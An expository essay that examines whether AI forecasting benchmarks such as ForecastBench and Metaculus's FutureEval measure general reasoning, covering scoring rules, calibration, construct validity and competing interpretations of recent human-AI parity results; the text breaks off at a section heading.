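# Whether forecasting accuracy measures general reasoning in AI systems

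## How forecasts are scored and what validity means

Forecasting here means putting probabilities on events before anyone knows how they will turn out. Weather services have published such probabilities for decades, and forecasting tournaments and prediction markets extended the practice to politics, war and economics. Researchers now also use it to test large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. They ask a model how likely it is that a government will lose a vote or a price will rise, wait for the outcome, and compare it with the model's answer. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) that several of the best systems are now statistically level with superforecasters, people with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

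The organisations behind the two main benchmarks think the scores reflect more than forecasting skill. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by the institute's researchers Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, calls forecasting "a valuable proxy for general intelligence" because it draws on data gathering, causal reasoning, probabilistic thinking and the synthesis of information. Metaculus, a forecasting platform with its own AI benchmark, describes prediction as "one of the few ways to evaluate reasoning against reality". But a model could also score well because it found the right news article, copied a market price, or knew how often events of that kind happen. Telling these explanations apart takes some knowledge of how the scores work and some agreement on what it means for a test to measure an ability.

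### From a probability to a score

A forecasting question asks for the probability of a future event and specifies in advance the date and criteria for deciding the answer. "Will a human step foot on Mars by 2030?" is a typical yes-or-no question. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

The usual measure of error is the Brier score. For a forecast f and an outcome o (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), it is (f − o)², averaged over all the questions a forecaster answered, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *ForecastBench* that someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is the score of an uninformed forecaster.

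Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p but reports f, their expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which equals p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when f equals p, so reporting their true belief gives them the lowest, and therefore best, expected score. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule, and many natural-looking rules lack it. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of predicting whether a fair die will land on six. If the score were simply the probability given to the correct answer, with higher scores being better, a forecaster who reported the true chance of about 17% would average 0.72, while one who reported 5% would average 0.80, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

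Metaculus bases its scores on a different proper rule, the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. This rule penalizes misplaced certainty severely. Moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the score by less than 0.01 if the forecaster is right and lowers it by 2.3 if the forecaster is wrong. The peer score takes a forecaster's log score on a question, subtracts each other forecaster's, averages the differences and multiplies by 100. The peer scores on any question therefore sum to zero, and a positive score means the forecaster's log score was above the average of the others'. With only two forecasters, the peer score compares them directly. If a team of AI systems gives 60% to an event, a team of people gives it 75%, and it happens, the AI team scores 100 × ln(0.60/0.75), or about −22. If it doesn't happen, the AI team scores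 about 47.

All these rules score forecasts against the actual outcome, which is the main attraction of forecasting as a test. Grading an exam requires an examiner who knows the answers, and grading an essay requires a reader who can tell sound analysis from fluent analysis. Such readers become scarce as models improve. Scoring a forecast requires neither, because nobody has to know the answer when the model gives its own. The answer also cannot have been in the model's training data, because it did not yet exist.

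The cheapest alternative judge is another language model, but evidence suggests that using one distorts results. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see which pairs of benchmarks ranked the models in similar order. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, two benchmarks that both used a language model as judge tended to agree, whether or not they were meant to test the same thing. In a regression that contrasted this kind of judging with every other format, the coefficient was 0.526 for shared judging and slightly negative for shared subject matter.

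Outcomes are a fair but noisy measure of forecast quality. If an event given a 70% chance doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been the best one possible, so only averages over many questions are very informative. People also have to write and apply the criteria for resolving each question, and Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 tournament. Scores depend only on the forecast probability and the outcome, so a model that reached 85% through bad reasoning gets the same credit as one that reached it through good reasoning.

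### Calibration and resolution

Two forecasters can arrive at the same Brier score by different routes, so it helps to take the score apart. It splits into three quantities:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on the questions. If a share b of the events happen, it equals b(1 − b), which is largest when half of them do. Calibration error measures how far a forecaster's probabilities are from how often the events happen. To calculate it, one groups the questions by the probability they received, squares the difference between that probability and the fraction of the group's events that happened, and averages the squares, weighting each group by its size. Resolution measures how well a forecaster gives different probabilities to questions that turn out differently. The calculation is the same, except that it compares each group's frequency with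 the overall frequency instead of the forecast probability. Resolution has a minus sign because higher resolution lowers the score, and lower scores are better.

Suppose forecaster A gives each of ten events a 30% chance, and three of them happen. Uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A scores 0.49 on each of the three events that happen and 0.09 on each of the seven that do not, for an average of 0.21. A is perfectly calibrated, since events given a 30% chance happened 30% of the time, but the forecasts do not distinguish events that happen from those that do not. Resolution is therefore zero, and the average score equals the uncertainty.

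Forecaster B gives a probability of 0.6 on five of the questions, three of which resolve yes, and 0 on the other five, none of which do. The squared errors on the first five add up to 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 1.2 and the rest are zero, so the average over all ten is 0.12. B is also perfectly calibrated. The frequency in each of B's groups differs by 0.3 from the overall frequency of 0.3, so resolution is 0.3² = 0.09, which is the whole difference between the two forecasters' scores.

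A third forecaster, C, sorts the questions exactly as B did but says 0.9 where B said 0.6, and scores 0.165. C knows as much as B about which events are likelier, so resolution is still 0.09. The extra 0.045 is calibration error, which comes from a gap of 0.3 between forecast and observed frequency on half the questions. Changing every 0.9 to 0.6 would give C the same score as B, though C would have learned nothing about the world. A developer can adjust a model's forecasts in the same way, so an improved Brier score may reflect a better grasp of events or only better calibration.

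Resolution is also hard to interpret when questions differ in kind. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that the standard Murphy and Yates decompositions suit repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain, but do not carry over readily to tournaments that mix topics, time horizons and question weights. The overall frequency in a mixed set is an average over events as different as riots, share prices and swimming records. A forecaster can then earn resolution just by knowing that world record holders usually keep their records for another month, while share prices rise about as often as they fall. B's five zeros might reflect insight, or just a type of question that almost always resolves No.

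The uncertainty term causes a more practical problem. In Metaculus's spring tournament, 67% of the yes-or-no questions ended in No. A forecaster who said 33% to all of them would have earned a Brier score of about 0.22 and beaten the coin-flipper without knowing anything about any particular question. If the events almost never happened, giving every question the base rate would earn a nearly perfect score. *An IRT forecasting model*, a paper that applies the statistics of exam-setting to forecasting, makes the point that a person's average Brier score depends on which events they chose to forecast. Comparing models that answered different questions therefore requires some correction for difficulty, and the two main benchmarks make this correction in different ways.

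### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a new round of its benchmark, ForecastBench, every two weeks. Since the benchmark's relaunch in autumn 2025, each round has had 500 yes-or-no questions, half dataset questions and half market questions.

Software writes the dataset questions from templates, using public time series: share prices from Yahoo! Finance, economic statistics from FRED and DBnomics, conflict events from ACLED, and facts from Wikipedia. One question from September 2025 was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the 400-metre individual medley record a month later. Another was whether the Philippines would have more riots over a coming 30-day period than its average for the past year. Each question includes the current value of the series, and forecasters give probabilities for up to eight dates. In the original design, these ranged from a week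 to ten years ahead.

Market questions come from the prediction platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Most concern single events, such as whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 casualties among uniformed personnel, including at least one death, by a given date. On the main leaderboard, forecasters also receive the market's probability from about ten days before forecasts are due, which raises the scores of ordinary models a great deal.

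The Forecasting Research Institute treats the two halves, dataset questions and market questions, as different tests. It notes that dataset questions reward looking up data and establishing base rates (how often events of a given kind happen), which language models are well suited to do. In its view, market questions more often require judgment about novel events. The headline score is still the plain average of the two halves.

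To correct for difficulty, the benchmark subtracts an estimate of the question's difficulty from each Brier score. For dataset questions, the estimate comes from a statistical model that fits one term for each forecaster and one for each question, so a question counts as hard if good forecasters did badly on it. For market questions on the main leaderboard, the estimate is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. On these questions, an adjusted score of zero means the forecast was as accurate as the market, and a negative score means it was more accurate.

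The last step turns the result into the Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √adjusted Brier score) × 100

On this index, a perfect forecaster gets 100, someone who always says 50% gets 50, and someone who is certain and wrong every time gets 0. Without a difficulty adjustment, forecaster A above would score 54.2 and forecaster B 65.4. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, who introduced the index in March 2026, warn in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* against reading it as a percentage of correct answers. A forecaster who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that does not is on the right side of 50% every time but scores only 51.

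The Forecasting Research Institute also wrote that the index is proper because the Brier score is. A reader pointed out that this does not follow, because on a single question the index reduces to 100 × (1 − |f − o|), the same rule that rewarded exaggeration in the die example. The institute accepted the correction and explained that the leaderboard's ranking does not change, because the index puts forecasters in the same order as the adjusted Brier score it comes from.

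*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark's code and data, works through an example of the calculation. On the 57 market questions from the superforecasters' round that had been settled by August 2026, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830, compared with 0.1003 for the market price. Their adjusted score was the difference, −0.0173. The index takes a square root, and a negative number has no real square root, so the software first adds back the average difficulty of all market questions in the pool, 0.0769 at the time, to get 0.0596. This gives an index of 75.6.

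The average difficulty changes as more questions are settled, so the index can change even when the forecasts don't. The same forecasts had an index of 80.3 in April. Dominus concludes that index values from different dates are not comparable, and that the adjusted score is the better number to quote. That seems right, and the same caution applies to any claim that models "gained three points" over a few months. Comparing two forecasters on the same day avoids this drift, though the size of the gap between them still depends on the pool.

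The comparison with humans rests on limited data. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, and the institute compares them with current models by statistical extrapolation, which it says grows less reliable with time. It has announced a new round for autumn 2026. Its leaderboards also differ in what they allow. The baseline leaderboard, which the institute has said it plans to retire, gives models neither tools nor market prices. The tournament leaderboard, the source of the comparisons with superforecasters, allows search, fine-tuning, the pooling of several models and any other method a team devises. Its scores therefore measure a model together with its scaffold, the program that runs its searches and combines its forecasts.

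### FutureEval

Metaculus's benchmark, FutureEval, uses questions that people write and curate, and largely avoids the entertainment questions common on prediction markets. In the spring 2026 set, 56% of the questions were yes-or-no, 13% were multiple choice, and 31% required a full probability distribution over a number, such as Tesla's deliveries in a quarter.

FutureEval includes a leaderboard of models that all receive the same prompt. The prompt casts the model as a professional forecaster in a job interview and supplies a summary of recent news. The model has to state how much time remains, what would happen if nothing changed, and one scenario for each answer before giving a number. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. The program typically runs the prompt five times and combines the answers.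 Metaculus then estimates a skill score for each model from head-to-head comparisons, with OpenAI's GPT-4o fixed at zero. It counts only forecasts made within a year of the model's first forecast, since models get worse as their training data ages.

Using the same prompt for every model makes differences between models easier to attribute to the models themselves, but the bots still get outside help. Most of them get their news from a commercial search service, and the prompt gives them all a forecasting technique that a weaker forecaster might not have thought of.

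The other part is an open tournament in which developers enter bots they designed. In spring 2026, 173 bots, 62 of them run by Metaculus, competed on 297 scored questions. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus picks for their track records, answered 99 of the same questions. The bots had an hour and a half to answer each question. The professionals had three days, could discuss it among themselves, and kept their forecasts hidden so that no bot could copy them. Metaculus formed a bot team by pooling the forecasts of the ten bots that did best on the other questions, so luck on the 99 shared questions could not affect which bots were chosen. The professionals scored higher than the bot team, but the difference was too small to be statistically significant.

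Compared with ForecastBench, FutureEval has people and machines answer the same questions in the same season, and it hides the professionals' forecasts from the machines. But it is smaller, and with 99 shared questions, a modest real difference between the teams could easily go undetected.

### What makes a test valid

A good forecasting score is not enough to show that the accuracy comes from reasoning. Psychologists have worked on the same problem in testing intelligence and personality, which nobody can observe directly. They use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test score reflects the ability it is said to measure.

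AI benchmarks have a poor record on validity. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Most of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, 35.2% compared it with other benchmarks of similar abilities, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

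Forecasting benchmarks do better than most on such a checklist. They use real events, where many tests use invented ones, and they include human comparison groups and report confidence intervals. They do less well on a recommendation near the top of Bean and colleagues' list, to measure only the intended ability. When a task needs knowledge as well as reasoning, Bean and colleagues advise testing the knowledge separately and adjusting the score. Bastani and colleagues name several skills that forecasting requires, but the leaderboard combines them into one score, broken down only by question type.

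Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what would establish validity. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts. Denny Borsboom's causal account requires that the ability exist inside the test-taker and cause the scores. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane's inferential account requires support for each conclusion that people draw from a score. The oldest account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955, defines an ability by its place in a network of expected relations to other abilities and to observable performance. On this account, a test is valid to the extent that its scores show those relations.

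Freiesleben prefers the network account for language models because the causal account requires evidence about a model's inner workings that research has so far supplied only for narrow behaviours, and the inferential account does little to define "reasoning". In human psychology, the network for reasoning is well developed. The leading theory of cognitive abilities places reasoning above narrow tasks such as continuing a number series, solving a syllogism or planning several steps ahead, and beside other broad abilities such as working memory. It predicts that people who reason well will also have good working memory. Freiesleben's illustration treats emotional intelligence as unrelated to reasoning.

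Two kinds of evidence support a test's validity. Convergent evidence is agreement with tests of the same ability or closely related ones, and discriminant evidence is a lack of agreement with tests of other things. For example, a thermometer's readings should rise and fall with those of other thermometers, but they should not rise and fall with a barometer's when the temperature is steady.

Borsboom objects that correlations, however strong, do not show what produces a score. Freiesleben replies that if a real cause exists, it should at least produce these correlations, so their absence would count against the test. The network is therefore useful for rejecting claims, but it is a weaker basis for confirming them.

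For AI systems, discriminant validity is harder to show than convergent validity. Desai and colleagues examined capability benchmarks and found that tests labelled "reasoning" agreed with tests labelled "knowledge" about as well as with one another. On individual test items, a single underlying ability predicted models' answers to both kinds of test about as well as two separate abilities did. They concede that their analysis does not remove the general tendency of stronger models to do better at everything. Tests can still be distinguished when the abilities they measure really conflict. For example, tests of whether models refuse harmful requests were clearly distinct from tests of whether they refuse harmless ones. But a finding that models good at forecasting are also good at reasoning puzzles would prove little by itself, since those models are probably good at trivia as well.

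### What general reasoning would have to predict

The network approach does at least turn a vague claim into expectations that could fail. Suppose "general reasoning" means the ability to draw sound conclusions from given information across unfamiliar subjects. If forecasting scores measured it, one would expect the following:

- Models that forecast better should also do better on reasoning tests that share neither format nor subject matter with forecasting, and this link should be tighter than the link with tests of factual recall.
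- The ranking of models should largely survive when every model gets the same documents. If it changes more with the search tool than with the model, the score mostly reflects access to information.
- Good models should beat a forecaster who merely repeats the supplied price or the base rate, above all on questions where neither is much of a guide.
- The advantage should lie mainly in resolution. If a mechanical correction of overconfident probabilities closes most of the gap between two models, calibration was the difference between them.
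- Sound arguments should produce better forecasts than unsound ones, and damaging a model's reasoning should damage its accuracy.
- The skill should carry over to problems that need the same kind of inference but will never have a recorded outcome.

Forecasting accuracy could fail some of these tests of validity and still be worth measuring, because failure would count only against the claim that it measures general reasoning. A system that forecasts well by finding the right article quickly is useful to anyone who needs a probability, and gathering news is arguably part of good judgment in people too.

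If forecasting scores and reasoning tests ranked models differently, the disagreement alone would not show why. The forecasting questions might be poor, the reasoning tests might be poor, or reasoning in language models might relate to other abilities differently than it does in people. Freiesleben advises suspecting the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature, but here it is less obvious which benchmark to suspect. Forecasting outcomes are harder to dispute than the answer keys of most reasoning tests, but forecasts also depend more on things other than reasoning.

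## Three views of what the scores show

People who disagree about what forecasting scores measure mostly accept the same results. On both main benchmarks, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as top human forecasters, or fall short by too little to detect in the data. Some observers take this as evidence that the systems reason well in general. Others attribute the scores mainly to data access, statistics and borrowed market prices. Still others think the skill is real but is only one part of good judgment. The headline results are consistent with all three views.

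### Parity on ForecastBench

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found systems from three developers level with superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then evaluates their reasoning and produces a final probability. The institute tested whether chance could explain each system's shortfall against the superforecasters. For Cassi the p-value was 0.41, which means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

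A p-value of 0.14 is far from proof of equality, since a small but real human lead could easily produce one. The institute wrote that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. Even so, parity came sooner than some had expected. Bastani and colleagues reported in October 2025 that the statistician Nate Silver had predicted it would take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen had said one or two.

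Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports Brier Index scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models without special tuning. A score of 68.9 is much better than guessing but well short of perfect prediction. The gap between specialised systems and ordinary models is larger than the gap between superforecasters and the public. Much of the disagreement is about why the specialised systems do better than ordinary models.

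The human lead lasted longest on market questions, which the institute considers the better test of judgment. In April, superforecasters scored 80.3 and the nearest AI system scored 75.8. By August, according to Dominus, Cassi led the superforecasters by 76.6 to 75.6. That one-point lead is small. Cassi's average Brier score was 0.0220 better than the market's (95% interval 0.0055 to 0.0403), and the superforecasters' was 0.0173 better (95% interval 0.0016 to 0.0354).

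### The dispute over the 2024 baseline

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions to governments, charities and businesses, rejected the comparison within weeks. Its *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems, which keep improving, are being compared with human performance measured in July 2024. The comparison would be misleading if human forecasters have improved since then, for instance by using AI themselves, or if the correction for question difficulty is wrong, but the age of the human results alone wouldn't make it unfair.

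The correction matters because the people and the machines answered entirely different questions, but the institute admits that it grows less reliable over time. Dominus checked whether differences in how certain the market prices were had biased the comparison. The typical forecaster does best relative to the market when prices are uncertain, and the superforecasters' questions had a different mix of near-certain and uncertain prices from the machines' questions. Adjusting for the mix moved the superforecasters' margin over the market only from 0.0173 to 0.0179, so this particular bias is negligible. However, the whole human result on market questions still comes from 57 settled questions, which count as much in the overall score as 521 dataset questions.

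Good Judgment also objects to the conditions under which the superforecasters worked. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, says they answered a large volume of questions under severe time limits and without teams. It says about eight people answered each question, whereas the company assigns at least 16 to a basic commercial order, combines their forecasts in structured ways, has colleagues challenge them, and updates the forecasts as news arrives. The company cites randomised research in which teams consistently beat individuals.

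This is a good argument against the claim that AI has matched the best that people can do. It is a weaker argument against the claim that AI has matched skilled people working mostly alone, which is closer to what the benchmark tested. The company also makes a point that affects even this narrower claim, which is that the types and sources of the dataset questions are now public, so developers can prepare for them in a way the superforecasters of 2024 could not.

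The institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but had published no results by early December. Good Judgment has said that results from a second round on the old design would just go out of date again. It would prefer a continuing contest with regular updates, questions from decision-makers and public forecasts.

### FutureEval season by season

Metaculus's tournament avoids the baseline problem because the team of professionals and the team of top bots answer the same questions. In the head-to-head scores below, a negative number means the professionals did better.

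| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant human lead? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If the professionals give 70% to an event that then happens, the bots score about −20 if they gave it 57% and about −1.4 if they gave it 69%. So the difference between the teams went from substantial to tiny in under a year. The first four seasons show no such trend. Metaculus notes that the margins of error in those seasons were wide enough for the bots' true level to have been about −15 throughout.

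*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' lead was not statistically significant (two-sided p = 0.935). The change since spring was not significant either. Neither season's results prove a tie. The 95% interval for spring ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which is consistent with a modest lead for either side.

The bots do less well when forecasters are compared individually. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and in summer four did. Pooling forecasts seems to have helped the bots more than the professionals, perhaps because the professionals could already see one another's forecasts and so had less independent information to combine. The bots' performance also depends increasingly on their scaffolds. In Q2 2025, a bot that gave one prompt to OpenAI's o3 model came second of 96. By spring 2026, the best bot of that kind was 18th of 173.

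Good Judgment's July article quoted an earlier statement by Metaculus that professionals had led every season "by a large margin". That was true of the results published at the time, but the spring and summer analyses came out later, in September and December. Anyone who argues that forecasting scores overstate what AI can do must now explain close results on shared questions as well as the extrapolated ones.

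### The reasoning view

The case for treating forecasts as a test of reasoning is older than language models. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, now president of the Forecasting Research Institute, noticed that respected analysts of the Cold War disagreed on fundamental matters, and he wondered how much their expertise was worth. He collected predictions that events could prove right or wrong, and found that the specialists did barely better than chance. Harford points out that the title of Tetlock's 2005 book on the project, *Expert Political Judgment*, refers to judgment rather than forecasting. Experts and language models are both good at producing plausible explanations, and a record of predictions gives people a way to check them.

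The institute and Metaculus both make a broad claim for such tests. In *FutureEval*, its introduction to the benchmark, Metaculus calls forecasting an "unfalsifiable test of real reasoning", presumably meaning one that nobody can fake, and says it involves finding information, modelling the world and judging under uncertainty. Its tournament subjects include elections, epidemics, nuclear risk, space, law and sport. A trick that works for oil prices is unlikely to help with a court ruling, so on this view a system that does well across the whole range probably has something more general than a collection of tricks.

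A model also cannot have memorised the answers when the outcomes lie in the future, as Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out about ForecastBench. It can still use memory in other ways, such as recalling from its training data how often incumbents win or ceasefires fail.

Some of Metaculus's findings fit this view well. In spring 2026, it entered eight models in two versions each, one standard and one set to reason for longer, and the second version scored higher in all eight pairs. Metaculus also found that the choice of model affected a bot's results more than anything else, and that clever prompting could not raise a weaker model to the level of the best ones. If scores mostly reflected access to news, the choice of model would probably matter less.

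In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published in July 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander calls forecasting "a messy human-level skill with contributions from all of our higher faculties". If AI systems far surpassed people at it, Alexander would expect them to do the same at other messy skills, such as persuasion and research. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting. They argue that much of the error in these forecasts comes from chance in the events themselves, and that trained people are already near the limit.

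If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, parity becomes harder to interpret. Near a ceiling, forecasters of different ability get similar scores, just as good and excellent students do on a very easy exam. An AI system could then match superforecasters without reasoning as well as they do, and a much better reasoner could score only slightly higher. Nobody has established where the ceiling is, and the institute says its benchmark still has room for AI systems to exceed the superforecasters' score.

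### The data view

Good Judgment is the main advocate of the view that the scores mostly reflect data and borrowed consensus. It has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts, though it says it uses AI throughout its work and favours combining human and AI forecasting.

Good Judgment's argument starts with the dataset questions, which make up half of ForecastBench. These questions have long historical records, clear base rates and quick feedback, so software ought to do well on them. Good Judgment says nobody would hire superforecasters to predict next month's temperature in a city, because meteorological models already do that. The company would be more impressed if language models beat the meteorological models.

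Good Judgment says that many market questions are similar. The Forecasting Research Institute's own examples included whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A sports database helps a great deal with the first, and a climate series with the second. Good Judgment's clients tend to ask about situations with little data and no close precedent, and its chief executive, Warren Hatch, has said that in those conditions machines are "backward looking by definition". Hatch has a point that a long data series is less useful when the conditions that produced it are changing, but the phrase is not very convincing, since people also learn from the past.

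One model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, and Good Judgment suspects that the top systems may also be following market prices, though less directly. The company cites a Financial Times test of an AI forecasting system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The system only matched the market, and before the April 2026 meeting it had relied heavily on market-based trackers, according to its written rationale. The company says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, they kept their forecast of a cut at 100% while the market's was in the low 90s.

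The Fed rate-cut example is weaker than it looks. Forecasting a cut at 100% when the market says 92% improves the Brier score for that decision by only 0.0064 if the Fed cuts rates, and worsens it by about 0.15 if it doesn't. The Fed also has only eight scheduled meetings a year, so the test covers few decisions.

Good Judgment has since offered a second case of human judgment adding information to a market price. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives a Brier score of 0.086 for the company's forecasters on 16 races, against 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket. Both scores assume that the Democrat won in Alaska, where the race was still uncalled. About two-fifths of the difference came from Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the winning Democrat a 52% chance and the market gave 43%. The superforecasters were also more confident than the market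 in the Democrats who won Ohio and Michigan. The comparison included no AI system, and because Senate races tend to swing together, a single correct hunch about the national mood could explain much of the result.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives a different reason for doubt. It warns that information from after the forecast date can leak into tests in many ways, which makes some claims of human-level performance hard to trust. Leakage is a serious problem for pastcasting, where the questions are already settled and a model may know or find the outcome. It is of little concern for ForecastBench and FutureEval, which score forecasts made before the events.

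FutureEval's results are harder for the data view to explain, because the bots have matched the professionals even though the questions are curated and the professionals' forecasts are hidden. A defender of the view can reply that a bot with a search engine may find a betting market on the same event, and that the results by question type suggest the bots' strength is statistical. In spring, the bot team beat the professionals by 3.47 points on numeric questions and lost by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions, though Metaculus cautions that these samples are small. Alexander also suggested in July, as a rough summary, that bots might be very slightly better in finance and people very slightly better at everything else.

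### The bounded-skill view

One can accept that AI systems forecast as well as top people and still deny that this is strong evidence about their judgment in general. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) takes parity on traditional questions as given and asks how the success "decays" on other kinds. The article is based on conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, who are now testing AI on conditional questions (what would follow if something else happened) and planning how to test causal ones. So the institute calls forecasting a proxy for general intelligence while also checking how far the skill extends. These positions are compatible, but someone who was sure that forecasting is such a proxy would have less reason to run the checks.

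The strongest argument for this view may be that human forecasting skill has also failed to carry over between fields. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions about AI with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitics, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Alexander adds that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, which it did. One such miss is weak evidence against a 5% forecast, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest that methods that work elsewhere were failing in this field.

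In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2025) tested several families of AI models on events that occurred after their training data ended. They found that accuracy varied sharply with the subject and with how the prompt framed the question. An average over many subjects can hide this variation. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns that good results on a test set may not extend to real-world forecasting.

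An example in Astral Codex Ten also shows a weakness in the bounded-skill view. Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty slowing AI development and enforce it through cryptographic checks on data centres. One said 1% and the other 2.2%. Alexander, whose movement had put much money and effort into such a treaty, decided that the question lay outside the range where these systems are reliable, but admitted that it looked bad to reject them the first time they challenged his worldview. Anyone who dislikes a forecast can dismiss it in the same way, by calling the question a new kind, unless the view specifies which differences between questions matter before the forecasts come in.

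Other writers separate prediction from judgment by looking at how people use forecasts. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* argues that faster, cheaper and more accurate forecasts will not by themselves be useful to decision-makers. Harford values the process as much as the number, because a planning exercise makes experts and decision-makers think through possible futures together, which they don't do when a machine supplies the probability. Good Judgment adds that someone has to choose the question. In its trials, AI systems wrote questions that presupposed data that didn't exist or missed the political context. These points suggest that judgment includes more than forecasting, but they don't establish how many of the other abilities judgment requires a good forecaster is likely to have.

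### A forecaster who changed his mind

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who writes about the field, published *Language Models Still Can't Forecast* in July 2025. He argued that the best models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He thought they might be the wrong tool because they seemed poor at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. Thirteen months later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he wrote that AI agents were now close to human performance. By then he had begun working with Preseen, which builds such agents.

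He changed his mind partly because he saw models solve important open problems in mathematics, which weakened his doubts about insight. He now thinks agents can reason through a question much as a skilled person does, and to that extent he has moved towards the reasoning view. He still considers AI's judgment generally worse than people's, because models lack the tacit knowledge of how things tend to go that people gain from living. But he now thinks judgment matters less to forecasting. He argues that people often rely on it because a full analysis would take too long. An agent can do in half an hour research that would take him a week, and can base nearly every part of a forecast on historical frequencies and detailed analysis. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans.

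De Neufville agrees with much of Good Judgment's description of what the machines do well, but rejects the idea that this makes their success less impressive. His position also raises a problem for the reasoning view. If thorough research can replace judgment in forecasting, then a high score is weaker evidence of judgment than Tetlock's original project would suggest, at least when the forecaster is a machine.

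### Where the views disagree on facts

This disagreement is partly about whether the word "judgment" should cover the patient gathering of evidence, but much of it is about facts.

The reasoning view is plausible largely by analogy with people, so it matters whether good human forecasters share general intelligence or instead knowledge, effort and practice. Supporters of the data view expect most of the differences in accuracy between AI systems to come from access to information, market prices, base rates and calibration training.

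If the reasoning view is right, forecasting accuracy should correlate closely with scores on unrelated reasoning tests, and better forecasts should rest on better arguments. But De Neufville's account raises the possibility that wide research makes up for mediocre arguments.

The bounded-skill view could still be correct even if the answers to all of these are favourable, because it concerns questions unlike those on the benchmarks. The disagreement about this view is over how quickly accuracy falls as questions become more hypothetical, more distant or less like anything in the historical record, and whether a model's score on ordinary questions predicts how much its accuracy will fall.

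## What forecasting skill reflects in people

The belief that accurate forecasts come from good reasoning rests largely on a tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. University teams competed to give the best probabilities on questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device within three months. The most successful team was the Good Judgment Project, which coined the word "superforecaster". *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) reports that IARPA wanted to measure the forecasting equivalent of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. It asked about subjects as varied as Ebola, Arctic sea ice and the gap between German and Spanish bond yields so that specialist knowledge would help as little as possible.

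### What predicted accuracy

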